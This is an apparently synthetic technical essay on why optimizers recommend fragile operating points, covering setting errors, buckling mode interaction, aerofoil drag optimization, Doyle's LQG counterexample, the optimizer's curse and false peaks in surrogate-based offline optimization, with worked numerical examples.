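# Optimizers that recommend fragile operating points, and how robust design guards against them

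## What makes an operating point fragile

An operating point is the set of values (temperature, pressure, flow, speed) at which the people in charge of a process intend to run it. A freeze-dryer has one, and so do a distillation column and an electric motor. Somebody has to choose it, and the choice usually serves a number such as yield, torque or energy per tonne. That number, as a function f of the settings x, is the objective. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for the settings where f is highest. (Where the number is a cost, the search runs downhill and only the signs change.)

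Trials on a real process are slow and expensive, so engineers often fit a model to the data they already have and search the model instead. Such a stand-in is a surrogate: it predicts the result of settings that nobody has tried. One common surrogate is the Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty at every setting. Bayesian optimization uses a probabilistic surrogate of this kind to pick each next trial, and its attraction is that it needs few of them. A learned optimizer is any system that chooses operating points or control actions by means of a model or policy learned from data, a policy being a rule that turns the current state of the process into an action. (Machine-learning researchers also use the term for a learned rule that trains neural networks, which is a different thing.)

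All of these procedures return exact settings, but no plant holds a setting exactly. If the optimizer recommends 182.0 degrees, the vessel might run at 181.6. Nominal performance is the performance when every factor has exactly its intended value. A fragile optimum is a setting that has the best nominal performance, but its performance falls sharply under the variation that occurs in use.

*Robust design optimization taking into account manufacturing uncertainties* (2022) searched for electric motor designs with high torque and little torque ripple, the pulsation of the torque as the rotor turns. One search ignored manufacturing tolerances and another allowed for them. The designs from the first search performed better when evaluated without manufacturing errors. When sampled errors were added, however, their average ripple was higher than that of the designs from the second search.

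### What varies in a running process

Quality engineers divide the quantities that affect a result into control factors, which the designer can choose and fix, and noise factors, which are impossible or too expensive to control in normal use. Georgia Tech's course notes, *Robust Parameter Design*, give an example from leaf spring manufacturing. Furnace temperature and heating time are control factors. Quench oil temperature is a noise factor because the plant can, with effort, keep it within 130–150 °F or 150–170 °F, but cannot control it more precisely. The classification therefore depends partly on money, since a better oil cooler would turn oil temperature into a control factor.

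The noise that matters most for an optimizer's recommendation is setting error, the difference between the value requested and the value at which the process actually runs. It is a noise factor acting on a control factor. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, writes it as f(x + δ), where x is the chosen setting and δ is the uncontrolled error. His example is deep drawing, in which a punch presses sheet metal into shape. The engineer chooses the punch force and the force that clamps the sheet, and the press applies approximately those forces. The size of δ may depend on x, so some settings can be harder to hold than others.

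Variation also comes from outside the process, through changes in air temperature, humidity, supply voltage and vibration, and through differences between batches of feedstock. In deep drawing, the incoming sheet varies in thickness and in its friction against the tool. For springs, *Robust Optimization of Spring Design under Variable Manufacturing Tolerances* (Sroka and Wierzchoń, 2026) uses ±7% as a typical scatter for the material's mechanical properties, but only ±2% for dimensions.

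No two reactors, sensors or motors are exactly alike, so an operating point that engineers tuned on one line may be slightly wrong for the next. Equipment also changes with age. Press dies wear, rubber washers harden and battery terminals corrode (the examples come from MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Concept of Noise in Robust Design*), so after a year the plant differs slightly from what it was when the data were collected.

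Textbooks classify these sources of variation differently. MIT OpenCourseWare counts incoming materials as unit-to-unit noise, and Georgia Tech uses nine categories. The choice of categories matters little, but it is important to distinguish setting error, which changes x, from weather, feedstock, unit differences and wear, which change the landscape f. Both kinds of change can cause the same loss. If wear raises the best temperature by half a degree, a plant that holds its old temperature perfectly loses as much as a new plant running half a degree too cold.

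Unlike disturbances to the inputs, measurement noise affects only the reading, not the product, and repeated trials average it out. Fröhlich, Klenske and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy-Input Entropy Search for Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization*, point out that ordinary Bayesian optimization copes well with noisy readings but generally cannot find settings that tolerate disturbed inputs. A simulator makes this problem worse because it treats every setting as exact, so an engineer can simulate a fragile optimum a hundred times and get an excellent result every time.

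### Settings, weights and coefficients

The words "sharp" and "fragile" turn up in at least three technical literatures, and each has a different thing being disturbed.

Disturbances to an operating point change its setting. The same is true of a learned policy that issues a control action every few seconds, because each action is a small setting with its own error. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) models this error either as a disturbance added to the chosen action or as a fixed probability that a different, possibly adversarial action replaces it.

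In machine learning, a sharp optimum usually has a different meaning, which concerns a neural network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts the weights until the loss, a measure of the network's errors, is low. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights leave the loss low, and sharp otherwise. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that networks at flat minima do better on new data, and some training methods are now designed to find such minima.

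Sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled, and weights have no natural unit. If a network multiplies its input by one weight, sets negative values to zero and multiplies the result by a second weight, then making the first weight ten times larger and the second ten times smaller leaves every prediction the same. But an error of 0.01 in the second weight now changes the prediction ten times as much. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that such rescaling can make minima much sharper or flatter without changing the function the network computes. Researchers then developed sharpness measures that this kind of rescaling doesn't affect. Even with those measures, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) found that image classifiers trained with standard regularization often ended at sharper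 minima than unregularized ones, yet predicted better and were more robust to corrupted images.

So a flat minimum in a surrogate's weights is no evidence that the process will tolerate small deviations from the temperature the surrogate recommends. The two can be connected, but the connection has to be shown in each case. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, link flatness in a policy's weights to robustness against disturbed actions, and report in simulation that the benefit extends to changed dynamics. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) warns that, for image classifiers, flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to track robustness to manipulated inputs.

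Control engineers use "fragile" in a third sense, which concerns errors in the controller itself. A feedback controller measures the process and uses a formula to compute a correction, and the formula's coefficients may be slightly wrong when implemented. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (Li, Shakouri and Camlibel, 2025) lists the usual causes: rounding, numbers stored with few bits, conversion between analog and digital, and the limited precision of instruments. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) gives examples of controllers, designed by standard optimal and robust methods, in which vanishingly small coefficient errors would cause instability, so that deviations grow instead of dying out.

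Some of that alarm came from how fragility was measured. In one example from the 1997 paper, a controller for a magnetic suspension appeared to tolerate errors of only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent. Moreira and Basilio recomputed this figure in *Fragility problem revisited*. The original calculation expressed the smallest destabilizing change as a percentage of the length of the coefficient vector, which is huge because the largest coefficient is near 8 × 10¹⁷. That change altered one small coefficient by 80% and hardly affected the others. If every coefficient may be off by the same percentage, the controller tolerates errors of 6.58%. Another example from the 1997 paper remained fragile, with a tolerance of 0.0377%, which Moreira and Basilio blame on badly chosen design criteria.

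*Maximizing the Closed Loop Asymptotic Decay Rate for the Two-Mass-Spring Control Problem* derives a controller that makes vibrations die out as fast as possible, at a rate of 0.7746. Rounding its coefficients to five digits cuts the slowest rate to 0.6622, a loss of about a seventh. The controller reaches the optimal rate by making six roots of one polynomial coincide, and coinciding roots are sensitive to small errors. If (t + 0.7746)⁶ equals 0.00001 instead of zero, the roots move about 0.15 away from −0.7746.

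A stability margin measures how far a controlled system's behaviour may differ from its model before the system becomes unstable, assuming the controller is exactly as designed. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) constructs cases where the controller with the lowest expected cost has almost no stability margin.

### What a small setting error costs

Back to settings. Suppose the plant runs at x + e, where the setting error e averages zero and has standard deviation s. For small errors the result is approximately

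f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·e + ½ f″(x)·e²

where f′ is the slope of the landscape and f″ its curvature. Now average over many runs. The slope term vanishes, because errors upward and downward cancel, and the average of e² is s². What remains is

expected result ≈ f(x) + ½ f″(x)·s²

At a peak the curvature is negative, so the second term is a loss. It grows with the square of the error, so a thermostat with twice the error causes four times the loss. The formula also avoids the unit problem that affects neural network weights, because switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes f″ and s but not f″·s².

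Slope increases the scatter of the result. The transmitted variance is the part of the result's variance that comes from noise factors at a given operating point. For small, independent setting errors, it is approximately the sum, over all settings, of slope squared times error variance. An engineer who needs a coating of a particular thickness therefore looks for an operating point where the response is flat. This is one of the ideas behind parameter design, which means choosing control factors so that noise factors have less effect. At the top of a smooth peak, the slope is zero and this leading term disappears, so the main effect of small setting errors comes from curvature.

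### Curved peaks, narrow peaks and cliffs

Curvature describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the optimum, and the loss from larger errors also depends on the rest of the landscape. If the optimum is a small pointed tip on top of a broad hill, the curvature is high and the formula predicts a steep loss. But the loss soon stops growing once the error exceeds the width of the tip, because the plant is then running on the hill, which may be nearly as good.

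An operating point on a narrow peak is fragile mainly because the results around it are poor, so a plant that misses the peak loses nearly all of its performance. The peak's curvature is also high, but this matters less. A useful measure is the robustness radius, the largest setting error under which the result stays above a required level. With several settings, the peak may be narrow in only one direction, so the result can be insensitive to pressure but very sensitive to temperature.

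An operating point can also be fragile because it sits at the edge of a cliff. *Robust Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Under Input Noise* (Daulton, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) describes the freeze-drying of vaccines, where a warmer shelf makes drying more efficient until the product reaches its collapse temperature and is irreversibly damaged. The nominal optimum is therefore at the edge of collapse. Curvature cannot be relied on to detect the cliff, because efficiency may rise in a straight line up to it. If the shelf is set exactly at the limit and errors fall evenly on both sides, half the batches are lost, even if a better thermostat cuts the error s to a tenth. The remedy is back-off, a distance deliberately kept between the operating point and the limit.

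### Two peaks

A hypothetical process has one setting, temperature, and two good operating points, peaks A and B. Peak A has height 100 and width 0.1 degrees. Peak B, ten degrees away, has height 90 and width 1 degree. Both peaks are Gaussian, so the result at distance d from a peak's centre is h·exp(−d²/2w²), where h is the peak's height and w is its width.

If the setting errors are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation s, the expected result has an exact formula. Averaging a bell-shaped peak over bell-shaped errors gives another bell with the same area and the larger width √(w² + s²). Same area and more width means less height, and the expected result at the centre is

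h·w / √(w² + s²)

| Setting error s (degrees) | Expected result at A | Expected result at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.02 | 98.1 | 90.0 |
| 0.05 | 89.4 | 89.9 |
| 0.1 | 70.7 | 89.6 |
| 0.3 | 31.6 | 86.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 63.6 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives 8000·s² = 19, so A is the better choice only while s is below about 0.049 degrees, roughly half the width of its peak. The curvature at the top is −h/w², which is −10,000 for A and −90 for B, and the curvature formula puts the crossing close by, at 0.045. The formula is accurate only for errors well below the width of the peak. At s = 0.3 it still works for B (86.0, against an exact 86.2) but fails for A, where it predicts −350.

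At s = 0.3, the mean at A is 31.6, which is higher than a typical run gives. Half of the runs at A give less than 13, and a few near the centre pull the mean up. At B, half of the runs give more than 88. If the plant must stay above 80, the robustness radius is 0.067 degrees at A and 0.49 degrees at B, and the process meets the requirement about 18% of the time at A and 89% at B.

A plant that can hold its temperature to within 0.02 degrees should run at A, because at that precision the peak is not fragile in practice. If the plant can only hold it to within 0.3 degrees, it should run at B and give up ten points of nominal performance, or pay for better temperature control.

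Fröhlich and colleagues found a landscape much like this invented one when they simulated a spacecraft that coasts to its target using the gravity of planets. The two settings were starting speed and starting angle, and the error in the angle had a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Ordinary Bayesian optimization explored a broad, good region within its first few trials. After 10 to 15 trials it found a nominally better optimum that is sensitive to the angle, and it kept searching there. A method that scored plans by their expected result under the errors found the robust optimum instead, and its shortfall was almost a hundred times smaller.

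The ordinary search had already reached peak B before it moved to A. When does an optimizer select A, and what would make it select B instead?

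## Why the best design on paper can be fragile in reality

An optimizer that scores settings by their nominal result selects peak A because A is higher. The width of a peak doesn't enter the score, so being narrow is no disadvantage. That explains why a search fails to avoid fragile optima, but not why the highest peaks should so often be narrow, even when the model is exactly right. (A learned model can also contain peaks that the process lacks, but that is a separate problem.)

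The usual argument that optimization produces fragile designs has three premises. The objective has no term for margin, the gap between the conditions a design is meant for and the conditions it can survive. Adding margin increases something the objective penalizes, such as weight, drag or control effort. And the optimizer can adjust variables that trade margin for performance. Under these premises, the search keeps reducing margin until it reaches a constraint or further reductions no longer improve the objective. The optimum may be quite tolerant if any premise is false. Engineers have studied this trade-off most closely in buckling structures, wings and feedback controllers, and the argument has exceptions in each field.

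### Buckling loads that coincide

A slender column stays straight until its load reaches a critical value, then bows sideways. This is called buckling, and the shape the column takes is called a buckling mode. A thin-walled column has at least two kinds of buckling mode, because the whole column can bow or its walls can wrinkle.

A designer is choosing the width of a square tube whose length and weight are fixed, so a wider tube has thinner walls. The load at which the whole tube bows grows with the square of the width, while the load at which the walls wrinkle falls with the fourth power. Making the tube 10% wider raises the bowing load by 21% and lowers the wrinkling load by 32%. The tube fails at whichever load is lower, so the strongest tube on paper is the one where the two loads are equal. At any other width, one load is higher than the other, and the excess adds no strength, so a search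 for strength per kilogram removes it.

Much more complicated optimal designs also have several buckling modes that share the lowest load. Prabha and Kumar (2026), in *Topology optimization with buckling constraints*, counted these modes in computed designs and found two for a column clamped at both ends, three for a reinforced wall and four for a hinged plate under shear.

Coincident buckling loads are harmful because the buckling modes interact. In the tube, wrinkles soften the wall on one side, which lets the column bow more easily, and the bow then presses harder on the softened side. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) notes that two classic examples, one of them a stiffened plate, remain stable after buckling if the two loads are well separated, but become highly unstable as the loads approach each other. J. M. T. Thompson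 gave this warning in the title of a 1972 paper, *Optimization as a generator of structural instability*. *Postbuckling Theory*, a survey by Hutchinson and Koiter from about the same time, called it "naive" to design a structure by equalizing its local and overall buckling stresses.

### Koiter's law

Warner Koiter worked out the cost of small imperfections in his 1945 doctoral thesis. Suppose a structure can buckle equally well to either side and loses strength as the buckle grows. It also has an imperfection of size ε, perhaps a slight initial bow or an off-centre load. At a sideways deflection z, the load it carries, as a fraction of the perfect structure's buckling load, is approximately

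load ≈ 1 − k·z² − ε/z

The term k·z² is the strength lost as the buckle grows, and ε/z is the effect of the imperfection. As z increases, the load rises to a maximum and then falls, and the structure fails at the maximum. Setting the slope to zero gives z³ = ε/2k, so the loss at failure is

loss ≈ 3·k^(1/3)·(ε/2)^(2/3) = c·ε^(2/3)

where the constant c depends on the structure. With c = 1, imperfections of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 cost 1%, 4.6% and 21.5% of the load.

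At a smooth peak, holding the setting ten times more accurately cuts the loss to a hundredth, but under Koiter's law, a structure built ten times more accurately still has more than a fifth of the original loss. The loss is even larger for structures that buckle more readily to one side, because the exponent is 1/2. With c = 1 again, an imperfection of 0.001 then causes a 3.2% loss.

Kouhia and colleagues model a column as a rigid bar on a rotational spring, with a price that rises with its thickness and the strength of its steel. The cheapest design that carries the load on paper uses steel just strong enough not to yield while the column is perfectly upright. If the column leans slightly, it also has to resist bending, and it has no spare strength for that. In the simpler version of their equation, which ignores the effect of the vertical load on bending strength, a column 20 times as long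 as it is wide loses 5% of its capacity if it leans by 0.1 millimetres per metre, and 20% if it leans by 1 millimetre per metre. Steel of twice the strength would reduce the 20% loss to about 14%, but it doubles the price without adding any capacity to a perfectly upright column, so minimizing price alone rules it out. When they minimized price and sensitivity together, the resulting design still used the weakest steel allowed, but the column was stockier.

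### How large the shortfalls are

The most dramatic measurements come from thin shells. Hutchinson and Koiter report that in tests in the early 1900s, shells frequently buckled at loads as low as a quarter of the theoretical value. Peek and Triantafyllidis, in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, write that the buckling load of a compressed cylinder can fall by a factor of five or more. They also mention a lattice dome in Bucharest that failed at about 40% of its theoretical load.

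Neither source reports that anyone had optimized the shells or the dome, although these figures are often quoted as a warning about optimization. A plain cylinder has many coincident modes because of its shape. The failures are good evidence of how much harm coincident modes can do, but we can learn little from them about how often an optimizer creates the problem.

Tests on stiffened cylinders come closer to measuring the trade-off between buckling load and sensitivity to imperfections. A cylinder with ribs on the outside can have twice the theoretical buckling load of one with ribs on the inside. In theory, it may also be much more sensitive to imperfections, and Hutchinson and Koiter write that the few available experiments showed this.

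Simulations show that optimized structures can fail below their predicted loads. In *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) used an optimizer to select from a grid of 1,504 possible bars and form the stiffest column from a fixed amount of material. They required the buckling load to be at least that of the uniform starting design in one case and twice that in another. They then added a sideways push of one thousandth of the main load, which the optimizer had not accounted for. The columns with hinged bars failed at 90% and 88% of their predicted buckling loads, and those with rigid joints at 99% and 98%. The starting design held beyond its predicted load.

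Ferrari and Sigmund then constrained the behaviour just after buckling as well, and the resulting columns also held beyond their predicted loads. Under the main load, the hinged column deflected 20.5% more, and the one with rigid joints 37.4% more, than the stiffest columns, which had no buckling requirement. The added margin therefore reduced stiffness, which the objective rewarded, but most of the benefit of optimizing remained. The hinged column with the added constraint still deflected 75% less than the starting design, compared with 79% less for the stiffest one.

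Optimization doesn't always increase the shortfall. In the same work, the starting design of an L-shaped frame failed about 13% below its predicted load, and the version optimized with a buckling requirement failed about 10% below. Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, warn that optimized structures often become more sensitive to imperfections, but one of their examples is an optimized truss dome that is less sensitive than a non-optimal one. Optimizing often produces coincident modes, and how badly they interact depends on the structure.

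### Wings shaped for one flight condition

An aerofoil, the cross-section of a wing, keeps its shape in flight while the speed and the required lift vary, so the noise factor is the flight condition. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) started from an aerofoil he had designed for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus and used an optimizer to minimize its drag at a single lift coefficient (lift adjusted for speed, air density and wing area) of 1.25. He fixed the thickness at two places and the angles at the nose and tail, because without such constraints the search produced an aerofoil too thin to build.

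Drag at the chosen condition fell by 13% by Drela's count, or 16% by the drag coefficients he prints. But as he increased the number of shape variables from 5 to 40, the range of lift over which drag improved shrank almost to nothing. It shrank because the optimizer added a small bump to the upper surface. At this aircraft's low speeds, air separates from that surface and reattaches further back, leaving a bubble that causes drag. The bump filled the bubble at the chosen condition, but the bubble moves when the lift changes, so the new aerofoil was worse than the old one away from a lift coefficient of 1.25.

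Drela then asked for low drag at two lift coefficients and got two bumps. When he asked for it at six, he got six bumps. He blamed the problem he had set, because the optimizer had solved it correctly.

The number of shape variables matters because of the third premise. With only five variables, the search couldn't form a bump that fitted the bubble closely, which explains part of the aerofoil's tolerance. Drela suggested that the number of flight conditions in the objective has to grow with the number of variables. Li, Huyse and Padula proved a version of this in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range* (2001).

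Their proof supposes that the shape has n free variables and that the objective is a weighted sum of the drag at r flight conditions, with r no larger than n. For each condition, the slopes of the drag with respect to the variables form a vector with n components. At the optimum, the weighted sum of these r vectors is zero, so they span at most r − 1 dimensions. This leaves at least one direction in which the drag has zero slope at all r conditions. If the designer takes a small step t in that direction, the drag at those conditions changes only in proportion to t². At another condition, where the slope along this direction isn't zero, a step the right way lowers the drag in proportion to t. Leaving constants aside, a step of 0.01 lowers the drag by 0.01 at the new condition and changes it by only 0.0001 at the old ones. To rule this out, the objective needs at least n + 1 conditions.

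The proof also shows that a design at a smooth optimum can gain a small amount of tolerance with almost no loss of nominal performance, because performance hardly changes near the top. The square tube's optimum is instead the point where two curves cross, so making the tube 1% narrower immediately reduces its strength by 2%, and making it 1% wider reduces it by 4%.

Near the speed of sound, the main source of drag is a shock wave on the wing. Drela optimized a standard aerofoil for Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound), which removed the shock and cut drag by 37%, but drag rose considerably at lower speeds. *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* (Poole, Allen and Rendall, 2017) traces this to a theorem by the mathematician Cathleen Morawetz, which shows that in air without friction, a shock-free aerofoil develops a shock if the speed changes. A better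 search for shock-free designs therefore can't remove the fragility. Poole and colleagues instead maximized the aircraft's range, with speed as one of the variables. Their optimal aerofoils keep a shock and perform better away from the design speed.

Optimizing for several conditions can also work reasonably well. Drela optimized an aerofoil for four speeds together and considered the result an attractive improvement on the original, although it still had small bumps at the four shock positions.

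### Doyle's counterexample

Control engineers often try to minimize the squared deviation of a process from its target plus the squared control effort, added up over time. If the process is linear and sensors measure its whole state (for a moving mass, its position and velocity), the controller that minimizes this sum is the linear-quadratic regulator. Postlethwaite's email *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* (2000) lists its guaranteed stability margins. The system stays stable if the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by any factor, or up to 50% weaker. It also tolerates a phase error of 60 degrees, a lag of a sixth of a cycle.

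Minimizing the running cost produces a large stability margin as a side effect, even though the cost has no term for margin. A process with one variable shows why. Without control, the deviation x grows at the rate a. The controller applies u = −F·x, and any F greater than a makes the system stable. If the running cost is q·x² + u², the best value is F = a + √(a² + q), which is at least 2a. With F only just above a, the deviation would die out so slowly that its accumulated cost would be very large. The optimal controller therefore pushes at least twice as hard as stability requires, so the actuator can lose half its strength and the system will remain stable. The first premise is therefore false in practice, because minimizing this objective does produce margin.

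Most plants measure only part of the state. An estimator fills in the rest by running a model alongside the process and correcting the model with each measurement. If the noise is Gaussian, combining the optimal estimator with the optimal regulator gives the lowest expected cost. Engineers call this combination LQG control. In 1978 John Doyle showed by counterexample that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margins.

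His process has two state variables, and the marks on the left denote rates of change:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

The control action is u, and w is a random disturbance. A noisy sensor measures only x₁. The sensor noise has intensity 1, and the disturbance has intensity σ. The running cost is q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal action is −F times the sum of the two estimated states, where F = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal estimator corrects both estimates by D times the difference between the measured and predicted x₁, where D = 2 + √(4 + σ).

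Suppose the real actuator is m times as strong as the one in the model. If sensors measured both states, the system would be stable whenever m is greater than 2/F. Since F is at least 4, it would be stable for any m above a half, which matches the guarantee.

With the estimator, the outcome is different, because the model inside it still assumes that m = 1. Every control action moves the process by one amount and the estimate by another, and the next action depends on the faulty estimate. For the system to be stable, two coefficients of its characteristic polynomial, whose roots determine whether deviations grow or die out, must be positive:

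1 + (1 − m)·D·F > 0

D + F − 4 + 2·(m − 1)·D·F > 0

The upper condition means that m must be less than 1 + 1/(D·F). D and F are both at least 4, so this limit is never above 1 + 1/16. Sigurd Skogestad, a process-control researcher who recalculated the example, pointed out that even in this best case, an actuator 6.25% too strong or 12.5% too weak makes the system unstable. Increasing q or σ makes the system less tolerant of such errors. If both are 10,000, an actuator about 0.01% too strong is enough to make it unstable.

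An engineer can restore the margin. Skogestad designed another estimator on the assumption that the disturbance is enormous (σ = 10¹², with q = 1) and enters only where the actuator does. The system then tolerated actuator strengths from slightly less than half to 167 times the intended value. This estimator is no longer optimal for the noise that Doyle specified, so restoring the margin reduces nominal performance, consistent with the second premise. Skogestad also tried a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the deviation, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Tuned by his usual rule, it tolerated any increase in actuator strength and a decrease to a third of the intended value.

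Skogestad wonders whether poor margins are rare in practice when engineers choose reasonable weights. He points out that LQG control is in use almost everywhere, repackaged in model predictive control, which recomputes the best sequence of actions at every step, yet he sees little mention of the problem. He also considers Doyle's disturbance unusual because it enters both states at once. But by his own figures, with the more ordinary disturbance and both q and σ equal to 1, the system still tolerated an actuator only 8% too strong or 9% too weak. That result comes from one unstable process, and no survey of working plants shows whether poor margins are rare or common.

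### Errors in the controller's own coefficients

The argument from margin also covers Keel and Bhattacharyya's fragile controllers, because the design criteria treated the coefficients as exact.

Keel and Bhattacharyya's 1997 paper led to an exchange in the same journal, *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). Makila objected that the problem was already well known, that it came from poorly chosen examples, and that changing the optimization criteria would easily fix it. The recalculation by Moreira and Basilio partly supports his complaint about the examples.

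Makila's point about the criteria is an objection to the alarm about fragility, but it fits the argument from margin, because if a different criterion removes the fragility, the original criterion caused it. Removing the fragility may also sacrifice little performance. Some of the disputed examples minimize the worst amplification of a disturbance at any frequency, and in these cases some controllers tolerate coefficient errors and still come close to the optimal value.

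### Optima that are flat

Many optima are tolerant without anyone having asked for it. A standard example from inventory management is the economic order quantity. A shop sells a product at a steady rate. Each order has a fixed cost, so large orders are cheaper to place, but they fill the warehouse and raise the cost of storage. The yearly ordering cost falls in proportion to 1/Q, where Q is the order size, and the storage cost rises in proportion to Q. At the best order size the two are equal. If the shop orders r times that amount, its combined cost is

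½·(r + 1/r)

times the minimum. An order 10% too large costs less than 0.5% extra, and an order 50% too large costs 8.3%.

The objective has no term for margin here either. But the shop can vary only the order size, and the shape of the cost curve is fixed. The shop has no second variable, like the bumps on Drela's aerofoil, that could lower the minimum by narrowing the valley around it, so the third premise fails and the optimum stays flat.

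The curve is steeper on the low side, where an order 50% too small costs 25% extra. If a shop aims at the nominal optimum but its orders come out 50% larger or smaller than intended, equally often, it pays 16.7% more than the minimum on average. Its best policy is to aim about 15% higher, but even with errors this large, that only reduces the average extra cost to 15.5%.

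## How a learned model adds false and sharp optima

In the examples so far, the process itself was fragile, so even a perfect model would have reproduced the fragility. A surrogate model always has errors, and these create peaks in its predictions that the real process doesn't have. An optimizer that looks for the highest prediction tends to land on these false peaks.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 100 settings are equally good, and a surrogate estimates the result of each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The engineer picks the setting with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the plant's result will fall short of the prediction by about 2.5 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased.

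Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They calculated an average overestimate of 0.85 for three equally good options and 1.54 for ten. It keeps growing slowly, to about 3.2 for a thousand options and 3.9 for ten thousand. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call it a "selection tax". They prove that the average overestimate from screening N candidates is at most 2σ·√(ln N) if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They also prove that in some cases it grows in proportion to √(ln N).

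*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the curse doesn't require the options to be equally good. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, they originally gave an average overestimate of 0.22, which they later corrected to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The overestimate is this large even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. Shared errors also weaken the curse. A surrogate that overestimates every setting by five points gives bad forecasts but ranks the settings correctly.

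Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one expected beforehand. If those expectations have the right probabilities, the adjusted estimate of the chosen option is right on average. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from. A Gaussian process makes a similar adjustment automatically, because its predictions return to a prior average where data are sparse. But the adjustment depends on quantities such as the length scale, the distance over which the result changes substantially. According to *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2022), engineers typically infer the length scale from the same data.

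### Why high errors are also sharp

The calculation below shows why the curse affects the shape of the predicted peak as well as its height. The calculation is an idealized illustration based on standard properties of Gaussian processes, not a published measurement.

Take one setting, a temperature in degrees, and suppose that the surrogate's error behaves like a Gaussian process with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The errors at two temperatures a distance r apart have the correlation exp(−r²/2L²), where L is the length scale of the error. If the error at some temperature equals u, the expected error at distance r from it is

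u·exp(−r²/2L²)

A large error therefore tends to form a bell-shaped peak of height u and width L. Its expected curvature at the centre is

−u/L²

With u = 2.5 and L = 0.1 degrees, the expected curvature of the error is −250. At a temperature picked at random it is zero, because humps and hollows are equally likely, so the sharpness comes entirely from selecting for height. The standard deviation around −250 is √2/L², or about 141, and the error curves upwards in roughly 4% of cases. Cosmologists rely on the same link between height and curvature, and *Peaks and dips in Gaussian random fields* (2013) treats the two as jointly normal.

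The value u = 2.5 assumes 100 candidates with nearly independent errors. Errors at temperatures 0.3 degrees apart have a correlation of about 1%, so in a search over temperature alone, 100 such candidates would span about 30 degrees. With two settings that have the same length scale, they fit in a square three units on each side. Each extra setting greatly increases the number of nearly independent errors within the search range.

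A higher error peak is more curved but has the same width, L. The predicted peak becomes narrow when a smooth process is combined with a rougher error. Suppose the true result varies with a standard deviation of 2 and a length scale of 1 degree, and the error is independent of it, with a standard deviation of 1 and a length scale of 0.1 degrees. Where the prediction is 5 points above average, the process contributes 4 of those points on average and the error 1, in proportion to their variances. The expected curvature is −4 from the process and −100 from the error, so the error accounts for 96% of the curvature but a fifth of the height.

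If the surrogate's error is smoother than the process, it adds height to the predicted optimum but hardly any curvature. The assumption that the error is independent of the process also matters, because a surrogate that smooths its data heavily makes its largest errors at the process's narrow features.

### False peaks and true sharp peaks

In this example, the real process tolerates small errors around the recommended temperature quite well. If the plant runs 0.1 degrees off, the surrogate predicts a loss of about 0.4 points, but the real loss is about 0.02. The larger problem is that the surrogate overpredicts output at the recommended temperature by one point, so the plant falls short even if it holds that temperature perfectly.

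A false peak exists only in the surrogate, so the plant gets a worse result than predicted, but that result isn't necessarily sensitive to small changes in the setting. At a true sharp peak, the plant gets the predicted result only while it holds the setting. An engineer can tell the two apart by running several trials and recording the temperature each one reached. Poor results at the recommended temperature suggest a false peak, while good results there and poor ones nearby suggest a true sharp peak. Collecting more data near the recommended setting will correct a false peak, but a better thermostat helps only with a true one.

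An optimum can be both false and sharp near a cliff, where a small change in conditions makes the process fail. If a surrogate model overestimates the collapse temperature of a freeze-dried vaccine by one degree, the predicted optimum lies above the real collapse temperature, and drying there ruins every batch.

### Searching a model fitted to old data

Engineers who can run new trials will discover a false peak when they test it. Where new trials are expensive or dangerous, engineers use offline optimization, which fits a surrogate model to a fixed set of past results, searches the surrogate, and returns one setting or a small batch. No new trials check the surrogate during the search. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and Yuan, 2025) calls this method's typical failure "objective hacking", in which the search exploits the model's inaccuracies in regions the data don't cover.

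Many of these methods use gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the settings by a small step in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. In a made-up process, output is 100 at 180 degrees and falls by half the square of the difference from 180. The plant has records at 170, 174 and 178 degrees, with outputs of 50, 82 and 98. A straight line fitted to these points rises by 6 per degree, so gradient ascent keeps raising the temperature beyond the recorded range. At 190 degrees, the line predicts about 173, but the real output is 50. A neural network fits the three points better than a line does, but the data don't determine its predictions at 190 degrees either.

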